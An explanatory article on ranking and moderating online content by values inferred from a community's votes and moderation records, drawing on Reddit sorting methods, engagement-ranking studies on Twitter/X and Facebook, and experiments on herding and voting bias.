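# Ranking and moderating online content by a community's inferred values

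## How online content is ranked and moderated

Value-aligned curation means ranking or moderating online content by values attributed to a community. A computer model infers those values from the community's own records, mainly members' votes and moderators' removals. The platform then makes each new contribution more or less prominent depending on how well it fits those values. Most large platforms instead rank content mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, comment, share or keep watching. Engagement is a disputed target because people also click on and argue with posts they would rather not have seen.

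Platforms need a way to rank and moderate content because far more arrives each day than anyone could read. Curation is choosing and ordering the content people see, and the software that does it is called a recommender system. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a recommender, unlike a search engine, can offer items without a typed query. Moderation is enforcing and teaching a community's rules. Moderators mostly do this by removing content, though they can also encourage or reward the contributions they want more of.

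Much of the research on value-aligned curation uses Reddit, a discussion site where users post links, pictures and questions and comment underneath them. The site is divided into subreddits, forums whose names begin with "r/". Each subreddit is a community of users with its own topic and moderators. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a 2023 filing with the state of California, describes one content policy for the whole site and further rules in each subreddit, which the users who run that subreddit write and enforce. Facebook and TikTok rely mainly on automated flagging and paid contractors who apply the same standards everywhere. Reddit is convenient for studying differences between communities because thousands of them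 vote and moderate with the same software but by their own standards.

### One comment, from posting to display

Suppose that someone on r/askscience, a subreddit for questions about science, asks why ice floats, and a reader posts an answer two paragraphs long.

Software examines the answer first. AutoModerator, a tool that moderators configure themselves, looks for particular words or patterns and can flag a comment or hold it back. Reddit also runs its own spam detection across the whole site. Some rules, such as a ban on medical advice, are hard to write as a list of forbidden phrases. In August 2026 Reddit opened a newer tool, Rules Hub, to all newly created communities after a trial in more than 700. Rules Hub uses a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text that can write and assess text when given plain instructions. Moderators still write the rule, and the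 model, according to Android Authority, estimates whether a comment matches the rule's intent. Moderators also choose what happens to a matching comment. According to Social Media Today, they can have it sent to them for review, filtered or removed.

An answer that passes these checks joins a pool of candidates, the items that the ranking system orders. In a discussion, the pool is the comments under the same question. A feed's pool can be far larger. Reddit's r/popular feed, for example, draws posts from nearly all the subreddits that consent to appear in it, with exceptions such as those for adult content.

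The ranking system then gives each candidate a number and sorts the list from highest to lowest. For comments on Reddit, the number comes from votes. Readers can upvote comments they think well of and downvote those they don't, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Approval, meaning a user's positive judgement of a post, is usually recorded as an upvote.

Reddit's "top" order sorts comments by score alone, so a comment can rank high even though a third of the people voting dislike it. In 2009 Reddit introduced another order, "best", which uses the share of voters who approve and adjusts for small numbers of votes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe's example, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above a comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, although their scores are 9 and 20. The "best" order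 ranks comments by the lower end of a confidence interval, which is roughly the smallest share of approving voters that is plausible given the votes so far. With the constants in Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, this value is 0.62 for Munroe's comment with 11 votes, 0.54 for the one with 60, and 0.21 for a comment with a single upvote and no downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction for newcomers, also mentions the orders "new" and "controversial", the latter of which brings up items with many votes on both sides.

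According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, Facebook personalises the order of comments based on each viewer's activity, so two people can open the same discussion and find different comments at the top. Reddit's votes, by contrast, form one shared tally, so researchers can treat them as something like a judgement by the group.

The answer's position affects what happens to it next, because items near the top get more attention. The best measurements of this effect are for posts on r/popular, not comments. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts there every two minutes for about 11 months from March 2022 and analysed a random sample of 10,000. They compared posts that had drawn more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes with similar posts that had drawn fewer. The busier posts stayed on the feed longer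 and moved up it, and posts that moved up went on to attract more comments. The researchers matched posts on their recent history and ran no experiment, so unmeasured differences could explain part of the effect. Still, one would expect such a loop, because the feed's order probably depends on how recent a post is, how fast comments arrive and its score. (Reddit does not publish the full formula.) Votes determine the order of comments under "top" and "best", but r/popular appears to reward engagement as well, so Reddit is not a pure case of ranking by approval.

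Another member may decide that the answer about ice breaks a rule and report it. The report places it in the moderator queue, or "modqueue", where Reddit collects reported items and those that AutoModerator or the spam detection has caught. A volunteer moderator can then approve the comment, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread against further replies. The queue often shows too little information for a decision. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025, *Think about it like you're a firefighter*) surveyed 110 moderators who together moderate more than 400 subreddits, and most reported regularly leaving the queue to read the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions about the same item.

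Moderators can remove a comment however many upvotes it has. Votes and moderation decisions on the same comment can therefore conflict, so inferring a community's values from one may give different results from inferring them from the other.

### Values, norms and preferences

The answer about ice now has a score and perhaps a moderator's decision. These are only indirect evidence of what r/askscience values, because a vote can also reflect a local rule of conduct or one reader's taste.

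Stray and colleagues follow the design literature in defining values broadly, as whatever a person or group considers important in life. A community value is more narrowly a quality that members of a community consider good in contributions. On r/AskHistorians, where the public asks questions of people who know the history, one such value is evidence, and a good answer rests on sources. On a gaming forum, the value might be humour, and an in-joke that regulars recognise might outscore a careful explanation.

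A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how people in a community behave. Users of r/AskHistorians expect one another not to answer from a vague memory of a documentary, and moderators remove answers that fall short. Regulars of the gaming forum might expect complaints about a certain difficult level to get the same stock reply, though nobody has written this down. Drawing on earlier research, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan describe norms at three levels: all of Reddit, groups of similar subreddits, and single subreddits.

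Preferences belong to individuals. A reader of r/AskHistorians can care about evidence, follow every rule and still want to see only Byzantine history. A regular on the gaming forum may have tired of the jokes and come only for strategy advice. What these readers say they want to see are their stated preferences, which may differ a good deal from what their forum as a whole votes up.

Communities write down some of what they value, mostly as rules about what members must not do. What makes a contribution good is harder to find in writing, so it has to be inferred. An inferred value is one that researchers or a platform attribute to a community from its behaviour, not from its own statements. They usually do this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15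 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians and three gaming forums. They labelled each comment as valued or not by whether its score was high or low for its subreddit, then tested how well different models could tell the two groups apart from the text. Some were existing language models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments from a single community. Others were large language models given only a prompt containing the comment, a description of the community and, in some versions, a few examples or further instructions. One measure of success was the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random valued comment above a random comment that is not valued.

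Unlike a vote count, a classifier of this kind gives an estimate for a comment before anyone has voted on it. A platform could use the estimate to decide where the comment appears in a discussion. Moderators could use it to find and encourage good contributions by newcomers, and a similar model trained on past removals could identify comments that moderators would probably take down. All of these uses count as value-aligned curation.

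Goyal and colleagues' data labels each comment with its score, so the model learns to predict approval, not the reasons for it. Even when the prediction is right, it can be wrong to infer that members approved of a comment because it offered evidence or was funny. A high score might instead reflect an early posting time or a popular opinion. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that scores can fail to identify comments that are desirable but controversial, with roughly equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. They also left out comments that had been removed or deleted, so their models learned only from comments that survived moderation.

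### Who could set the values

"Value alignment" usually has a wider meaning in writing on artificial intelligence, where it refers to making a system act on the intentions of its designers and users even though nobody can specify the right action for every case. This definition doesn't settle whose values a recommender system should follow. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values from earlier studies and refined it with the help of a workshop of about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society, nearly all of them based in the United States. The list includes privacy, accuracy, entertainment and tradition. They did not intend it as a universal standard, and they note that its values conflict. For example, people who are free to say anything may make others feel unsafe. Someone has to decide how much each value counts, and there are three obvious candidates.

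The platform could decide how content is ranked and moderated, since it owns the software. It can apply one standard everywhere, including protections for outsiders whom a community might ignore. But a uniform standard suits neither r/AskHistorians nor a gaming forum well.

The community could decide how to rank and moderate content, through its members' votes and its moderators' rules. This respects the differences between forums, and it is the option that value-aligned curation is meant to automate. It also gives the decision to those who vote and to a small number of volunteer moderators. People who read without voting do not affect the score.

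Individual users could instead decide for themselves how content is ranked for them. They already do so to a small extent when they sort a Reddit discussion by "new" or choose to see all comments or the newest on Facebook. Finer control would let the gaming regular who is tired of jokes see fewer of them without affecting anyone else. But users can also make choices that harm themselves or others, as Stray and colleagues observe.

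Existing systems divide control over ranking and moderation in ways that are not always easy to see. With Rules Hub, a subreddit's moderators write a rule in ordinary language, but Reddit supplies the model that interprets it. A user whose comment is removed chose neither the rule nor the model. Ranking by inferred values would divide control similarly, except that members would supply the evidence by voting, perhaps without knowing that a model was learning from their votes, and whoever built the model would decide how to interpret them.

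The case for value-aligned curation depends on three questions. Can a model infer a community's values from votes and moderation records accurately enough to be useful? Who controls the result when the platform builds the model, the community supplies the data and the individual sees the resulting feed? And whose values take priority when members disagree? A model trained on pooled votes will tend to favor the majority's values, and if its rankings influence later votes, the majority's current tastes may become harder to change.

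## Three targets for a ranking: engagement, approval and values

A platform can rank content by engagement, approval or values. Distinguishing these three targets helps in judging whether clicks and comments already show what people value. If they did, value-aligned curation would hardly be worth the effort.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and describe the usual way of ranking by engagement. The system predicts how likely a particular user is to take each action on a particular post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

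ranking value = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Real systems often add hundreds of further terms.

A platform can rank posts by approval using their score or the share of voters who approve. Cunningham and colleagues class upvotes and downvotes as engagement, since voting is also something users do. But an upvote is normally favourable, while a comment can express contempt, so ranking by comments can promote posts that ranking by votes would demote.

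Ranking by values means ordering posts by how well they fit what the community considers good. This order can differ from both a ranking by engagement and a ranking by approval. Suppose three posts appear on a cycling forum one morning and the same number of members see each one. The figures are invented.

| Post | Comments | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that helmets are pointless | 300 | 90 | 160 | −70 |
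| A pun about inner tubes | 12 | 700 | 20 | 680 |
| A recall notice for a faulty brake | 5 | 60 | 2 | 58 |

A ranking by comments puts the helmet post first, although most of its voters disliked it. A ranking by score puts the pun first and the recall notice far behind, although about 97% of voters approved of each. If members think that a good post keeps other cyclists safe, a ranking by values should put the recall notice first, even though it is dull.

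The pun is harder to rank. It would deserve its position on a gaming forum whose members prize humour, but cyclists might enjoy it and still say that it doesn't matter much. Stray and colleagues observe that entertaining content may meet a short-term need, while informative content brings longer-term benefits. An upvote doesn't record whether the voter had the short-term need or the longer-term benefits in mind.

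Members' stated preferences about what they see can also differ from their views on what everyone should see. A member with another make of brake may think everyone should see the notice but not want to see it personally.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, argue in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that choosing to engage with something is a strong sign of getting value from it. They point out that news organisations also judge stories by views and clicks. Economists call preferences shown through behaviour "revealed preferences" and often trust them more than survey answers. For example, people may say in a survey that they want long articles about foreign policy and then never open one.

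Engagement data is also plentiful. Everyone who scrolls through a feed produces a record of what they stopped to look at, while few people answer surveys. A platform can therefore use engagement data to make predictions even for users and posts with no survey answers.

The commercial argument for ranking by engagement is that it keeps users. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from experiments in which platforms gave some users a chronological or nearly chronological feed. In 2020 the change reduced the time people spent on Facebook by an average of 20% over three months, and on Instagram by 10%. A group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The normal feeds in these comparisons also contained quality filters and other adjustments, so ranking by predicted engagement may not explain all of the difference.

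A chronological feed doesn't guarantee better content either. In the 2020 experiments, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Again, this isn't a comparison with ranking by engagement alone, because the ranked feeds also used measures of quality.

These are good reasons to think that engagement contains information about what people want, and that carelessly removing it from a ranking would make feeds worse. They don't show that people most value the posts with the most engagement, since someone can return to a site every day and regret most of the time spent there.

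### Staying longer than one wants to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who goes only by how much the guest ate will refill the bowl either way.

Their mathematical model divides the user into two selves. "System 2" thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user actually wants. "System 1" is impulsive and simply reacts to the current item. The user moves through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

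- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, and the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average with a net gain of v − W from each. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) more items on average, each of which costs the user W. The expected length of the session (T) and its expected benefit to the user (S) are therefore

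T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the site in the first place, and it stays away if S would be negative.

Take v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The average session is 5 items long and benefits the user by 10. Now suppose the platform changes its content and sessions double to 10 items. If the new content holds the user's considered interest for longer, with q rising to 0.9, the benefit doubles to 20. If it is only more moreish, with p rising to 5/6, the benefit halves to 5. A platform that looks only at session length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps increasing p, the benefit falls to zero when sessions reach 15 items, and beyond that the user abruptly quits.

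The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement still comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They also show that engagement and benefit can diverge even when users aren't impulsive, if content takes longer but is worth less per item, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

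We would need measurements to know how often real feeds resemble the chips. The model also depends on treating the reflective self as the real one. Someone who thinks an evening of idle scrolling can be what a tired person wants will be less troubled by a high p.

### What users of Twitter and X wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of engagement with stated preferences in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed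 and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how it affected their view of their own side and the other side.

Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied for the chronological tweets. The tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards a political opponent (0.24 SD), and they left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (0.17 SD). Yet participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD. They preferred the chronological selection only among political tweets, by 0.18 SD.

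The researchers next tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They scored each participant's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that favours their own side.

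That result comes from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare in that pool for readers to choose them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

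For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about their values instead of individual posts. The survey, in September and October 2024, covered 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. Among posts from accounts each user followed, the researchers identified those that X was more likely to promote in its "For You" feed, and compared the values in them with the user's own.

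They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists of values are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between users' values and the posts available from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between users' values and what the algorithm amplified. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, and the algorithm then tended to amplify the posts that suited them less. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

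Users' own behaviour may explain this. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. The correlations for replies were 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that rate, a 2% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's ranking value as a 54% chance of a like. People may reply to posts to object to them, and the ranking would then show them more posts of that kind.

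Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test, and their evidence for it is thin. The engagement data came from 149 people and 961 actions, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which suggests about 65 replies. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, presents the result as a preference for content that makes people angry. The study measured a mismatch in values, though, and readers don't necessarily hate a post that expresses values they rank low. The report also quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the platform has since cut recommendations of rage bait by an order of magnitude, so the 2024 figures may not describe the present feed.

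The results for books are milder. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested ordinary recommender systems on data from Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Doting used a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to ten basic values, and counted those words in each user's reviews and in the descriptions of the books recommended to that user. He then compared the order of the ten values in the two sets of text. The match was weak but positive, and it improved when he gave the systems the users' value profiles.

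"Weak" on Doting's scale means a correlation between 0.10 and 0.30. Ten values make 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, about 25 to 29 pairs would be in the same order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Some of this small agreement may come from subject matter, since someone who reviews war novels will use words about war. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that learning from behaviour must work against people's values. Finishing and rating a book takes more thought than writing an angry reply, and people don't choose long novels just to argue with them.

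### What platforms use besides engagement

Platforms have found that engagement is an incomplete guide. Most of those at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also rank by quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. Facebook once stopped using some of these scores, mainly those that demoted clickbait and ad-heavy sites, for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. In these cases, short-term engagement was misleading even for a company that only wanted people to come back.

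Platforms can also ask a random sample of users about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys in ranking, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use as "far from pervasive". Because so few people answer, a model has to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predictions and real answers. A platform can also influence the answers through its choice of question, because people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry.

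Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys helps keep users. Meta has since published some in *Retentive Relevance*. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They trained a model to predict the answers and used it to move videos up or down in the ranking. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

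A model that predicted whether people would return the next day rose in accuracy from 78% to 83% when it included their answers to the chosen question. Including answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%. What people consider worth their time evidently differs somewhat from what brings them back, and a company that depends on return visits has a reason to ask about the latter.

### The argument for ranking by a community's values

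None of these methods gives a community any say as a community. They predict what one person will do or answer, or they apply the platform's idea of quality to everybody. The argument for value-aligned curation is that something better is available:

1. Engagement misstates what people value.
2. Communities have values of their own.
3. Members' votes reveal those values.
4. Models can predict, from those votes, what a community will value.
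5. Ranking by the prediction serves the community.

The first premise is too broad. Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose for them, likes and reposts on X tended to match people's values, and Goodreads data produced recommendations that leaned weakly in the right direction. The premise is much better supported for political posts, and probably for replies and content that is hard to stop consuming.

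This narrower version allows a simpler remedy. A platform could keep ranking by engagement but give less weight to the misleading kinds. Facebook did something like this in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Value-aligned curation therefore has to do better than engagement ranking with sensible weights, not just better than the crudest version. The evidence for premise 1 also concerns individuals. Neither Milli and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues measured what a community values, so their results can show that engagement is a flawed target but not that a community's votes are a better one.

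Premise 2 would be false if communities differed only in their topics. It would be evidence against the premise if a model trained on all communities' votes, without being told where each comment came from, predicted each community's votes as well as a model trained on that community alone. It would also be evidence against it if members of the same forum disagreed about what makes a good contribution as much as strangers do.

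Premise 3 would be false if votes mostly reflected things like a comment's position on the page or whether voters agreed with its opinion, rather than the qualities members care about. Researchers could test this by hiding the scores, shuffling the comments and asking members which ones were good and why. If their answers bore little relation to the original votes, the votes would be poor evidence of members' values.

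Premise 4 can be tested by checking whether a model can identify valued comments it has not seen before. An AUROC near 0.5 would refute the premise, and so would a good result that disappeared on new topics. But a model could predict upvotes on the cycling forum almost perfectly and still rank the pun above the brake recall every time, so passing this test would not show that premise 3 is true.

Testing premise 5 requires an experiment in which some members get the new ranking and others keep the old one. It would count against the premise if members who had tried both preferred the old ranking, or if the majority was pleased but people with less common tastes stopped posting. Finding no effect on general well-being would be weaker evidence against it, because Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months,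 too little for most experiments to detect.

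## What an upvote measures

Premise 3, that members' votes reveal their community's values, treats a comment's score as a measurement. At best a score measures approval, and it counts only the approval of people who saw the comment and bothered to vote. As a formula:

score = views × (upvote rate − downvote rate)

The two rates are the shares of viewers who upvote and downvote. Suppose three people on r/askscience answer the question about why ice floats. The figures are invented.

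| Answer | Views | Upvote rate | Downvote rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,000 | 5% | 1% | 160 |
| Late | 500 | 12% | 1% | 55 |
| Disputed | 4,000 | 6% | 6% | 0 |

Readers of the late answer were more than twice as likely to upvote it as readers of the early one, and no more likely to downvote it. It still ended with about a third of the early answer's score, because only an eighth as many people saw it. With 4,000 views it would have scored 440.

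The rates need unpacking too, since people can approve of a comment without voting. Let a be the share of viewers who approve and b the share who disapprove, and let tₐ and t_b be the turnout in each group, meaning the share of it that votes. Then

score = views × (a × tₐ − b × t_b)

Only a and b describe what people think of the comment. Anyone who reads scores as approval assumes that views and turnout are similar across comments, or at least unrelated to their content.

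Upvote scores can mislead a model when more people see some kinds of comment than others. A joke takes ten seconds to write, while an answer with sources might take an hour and arrive after most readers have left. A model trained on the resulting scores could learn that the community prefers jokes, even if everyone who saw both preferred the sourced answer. Random differences in who sees a comment are a smaller problem, because a model trained on thousands of comments could average out most of that noise.

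### Position and timing

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, found a natural experiment on Hacker News, a site where users share links and vote on them. He compared articles with identical voting patterns in their first 30 minutes. Those that happened to start on the front page eventually became more than twice as popular as those that started on lower pages.

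Chan and colleagues' audit of Reddit's r/popular feed found that moving up at least one rank increased a post's rate of new comments over roughly the next two minutes by 8.0% (95% credible interval 5.8% to 10.4%), compared with staying put or falling. Moving up at least five ranks increased it by 10.2% (7.1% to 13.1%). Excluding toxic comments and those moderators had removed, a typical post at the top gained about one comment a minute. The rate fell fairly steadily down to rank 80 and then dropped sharply.

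The 8% gain is much smaller than the doubling on Hacker News, but it covers only a couple of minutes, and posts spent about six hours in the top 100 on average. Posts that moved up also drew more toxic and removed comments, but the proportion of such comments stayed about the same. One would expect this if a higher position mainly changes how many people see a post, rather than how they react to it. But the audit didn't record views or test the effect on votes, so it supports the first term of the formula only indirectly.

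Position also matters within a discussion. At the time of *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016), Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, although popular posts often drew thousands. Most comments get hardly any votes. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech et al., 2015) found that in six subreddits, including r/askscience and r/politics, slightly more than half of all comments had a score of exactly one, which is the vote Reddit automatically gives a comment on its author's behalf. Only 5% scored lower. A low score therefore means much more often that nobody voted than that people disliked the comment.

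### Herding

Voters can usually see how others have voted, and may follow them. Ordinary voting records can't show how often this happens, because a good comment would attract both early and late upvotes even if nobody looked at the score.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how earlier votes affect later ones by casting votes at random. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, according to iiab.live's *Social influence bias*, and left the rest alone. MIT News reports that the next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received an artificial upvote. Comments given an artificial upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users added enough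 upvotes to cancel the effect.

The site listed comments by recency, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of seeing a higher number. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result "path dependence", meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

Upvotes produced herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. If the same is true of subreddits, a high score in a political forum may depend more on lucky early votes than a high score in a computing forum does.

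Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, one program picked a new post and another picked a new comment from a post that was gaining popularity. The programs randomly gave each item an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. The researchers checked each item's score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

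| Experiment | Effect of one upvote on the final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | No significant effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, 93,019 Reddit posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, 96,486 Reddit comments | No significant effect | −37.4% |

A single early vote made a difference on both sites, but for comments the pattern was reversed, probably because votes on Reddit also change an item's position. One downvote might push a comment out of the 200 on display, where few people would see it and correct the vote. This is only a guess, since Glenski and Weninger didn't record where the comments stood. The averages are also sensitive to a few items with enormous scores. In tests that compared the whole distribution of scores instead of the average, upvoted comments did finish higher. The effect mostly disappeared when the upvote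 came an hour late.

### Who votes, and for what

Very few people vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Weninger, Johnston and Glenski, 2015) estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though this figure is rough and was not calculated from the paper's data. Low turnout would do little harm if voters were a random sample of readers.

Upvotes probably don't represent all of a community's members and opinions equally. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked members of twelve political subreddits about opinions they held on contentious topics. Members who posted more often were also more likely to upvote. Participants said they would probably upvote 83.0% of the opinions they held and thought most of the community shared, but only 65.4% of those they thought were in the minority.

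At these rates, in a forum of 100 people that splits 60–40 on some question, where each side sees one comment expressing its view, the majority's comment would get about 50 upvotes and the minority's about 26, so a 60% majority would look like a 66% one. I would not put much weight on the exact figure. The 439 responses came from roughly 60 people predicting their own votes, and the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors, such as how strongly people agreed with the opinion (p = 0.07).

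Some voters don't belong to the community. r/unpopularopinion encourages its members to upvote opinions that are unpopular. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) quotes a user who thinks that people instead upvote opinions they agree with and imagine are unpopular elsewhere. Reddit's newer design and its mobile app didn't show the forum's reminder about how to vote, and successful posts reached r/all, a feed that brought in voters from the rest of the site. A model trained on those votes might learn to identify opinions that voters agree with, which is nearly the opposite of the forum's purpose.

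### Coordinated votes and votes that cancel

Groups sometimes vote together to promote or bury something, which is called brigading. Reddit has tried to limit it with links that let visitors from another subreddit read a discussion but not vote in it. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of arguments about guns on Reddit, proposes showing how many of a post's votes came from active members, which would also help moderators notice brigading.

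Smaller manipulations are harder to catch. Glenski and Weninger describe users who ask a few friends for early upvotes, or who downvote competing posts about the same baseball game. They could not say how common this is, but one random vote had a large enough effect in their experiment that a few friends' votes would matter.

Another problem is that disagreement can produce the same score as indifference. The disputed answer about ice scored 0 because it received 240 upvotes and 240 downvotes. For their VASTU data, Goyal and colleagues labelled comments as valued if they scored above the 95th percentile in their subreddit and as not valued if they scored below the 70th. The lower group can thus contain comments that many members upvoted and many others downvoted. It can also contain many comments with no votes beyond the author's. If half of all comments are like this, as in Jaech and colleagues'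 data, they would make up about 70% of the group.

### The case for using votes anyway

Votes are a practical measure because they are free, every subreddit has them, and all of a community's members use the same buttons. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) compared scores with two kinds of paid reward, awards and gold, which users bought to honour a post. Paying for a reward probably takes more conviction than clicking an arrow. But even in the 100 subreddits that gave the most gold, the researchers could assemble only about 54,000 posts for their analysis of gold, compared with 813,000 for scores.

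Votes are also anonymous, so they may represent quiet members better than comments do. In 53.3% of cases where Zhao and colleagues' participants held a minority opinion they were unwilling to post, they said they would probably still upvote it. Studying only what people write would make the minority look even smaller.

Position doesn't outweigh everything else that affects votes, either. Stoddard estimated the quality of articles on Reddit and Hacker News by modelling how many votes each would get regardless of its position. He first checked the method on data from a music experiment in which the true quality of the songs was known. He found that quality and popularity were strongly related, and concluded that the most popular articles were probably the best. Because "quality" here means a tendency to attract upvotes, this is good evidence that scores follow approval, but not that people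 approve of what they value.

Researchers often cite *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) for the further claim that scores carry preferences specific to each community, as Goyal and colleagues do in VASTU. The study instead examined whether the voting buttons available in a forum are related to how its members argue.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. Moderators in nine of these had hidden the downvote button or both voting buttons. A language model classified the comments by their rhetoric, and the researchers compared each change with the same period in a similar subreddit that kept its buttons. After moderators hid only the downvote button, comments became more "deliberative", with more facts and structured arguments, and less "demagogic", a category that covers emotional language,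 unsupported claims and talk of "us" against "them". On r/politics, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9%. When moderators later hid the upvote button too, demagogic rhetoric increased again, rising from 13% to 16% on r/Conservative.

These results suggest that people write differently when others can reward them, though the researchers call the findings mainly observational. They never tested whether high-scoring comments were the ones a community valued. They call users' reactions an imperfect proxy for preferences, and report that some moderators had changed the buttons because members were using them to show what they liked rather than to judge whether a post belonged in the forum. VASTU offers better evidence for community-specific preferences, because its models trained on a single community's votes predicted that community's votes slightly better than models trained on pooled votes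 did.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to compare a comment only with others from the same community and period. A score of 50 might be high in a small forum and ordinary in a huge one, and using percentiles removes that difference. Percentiles don't correct for differences within a forum, so the early answer about ice would still rank above the late one.

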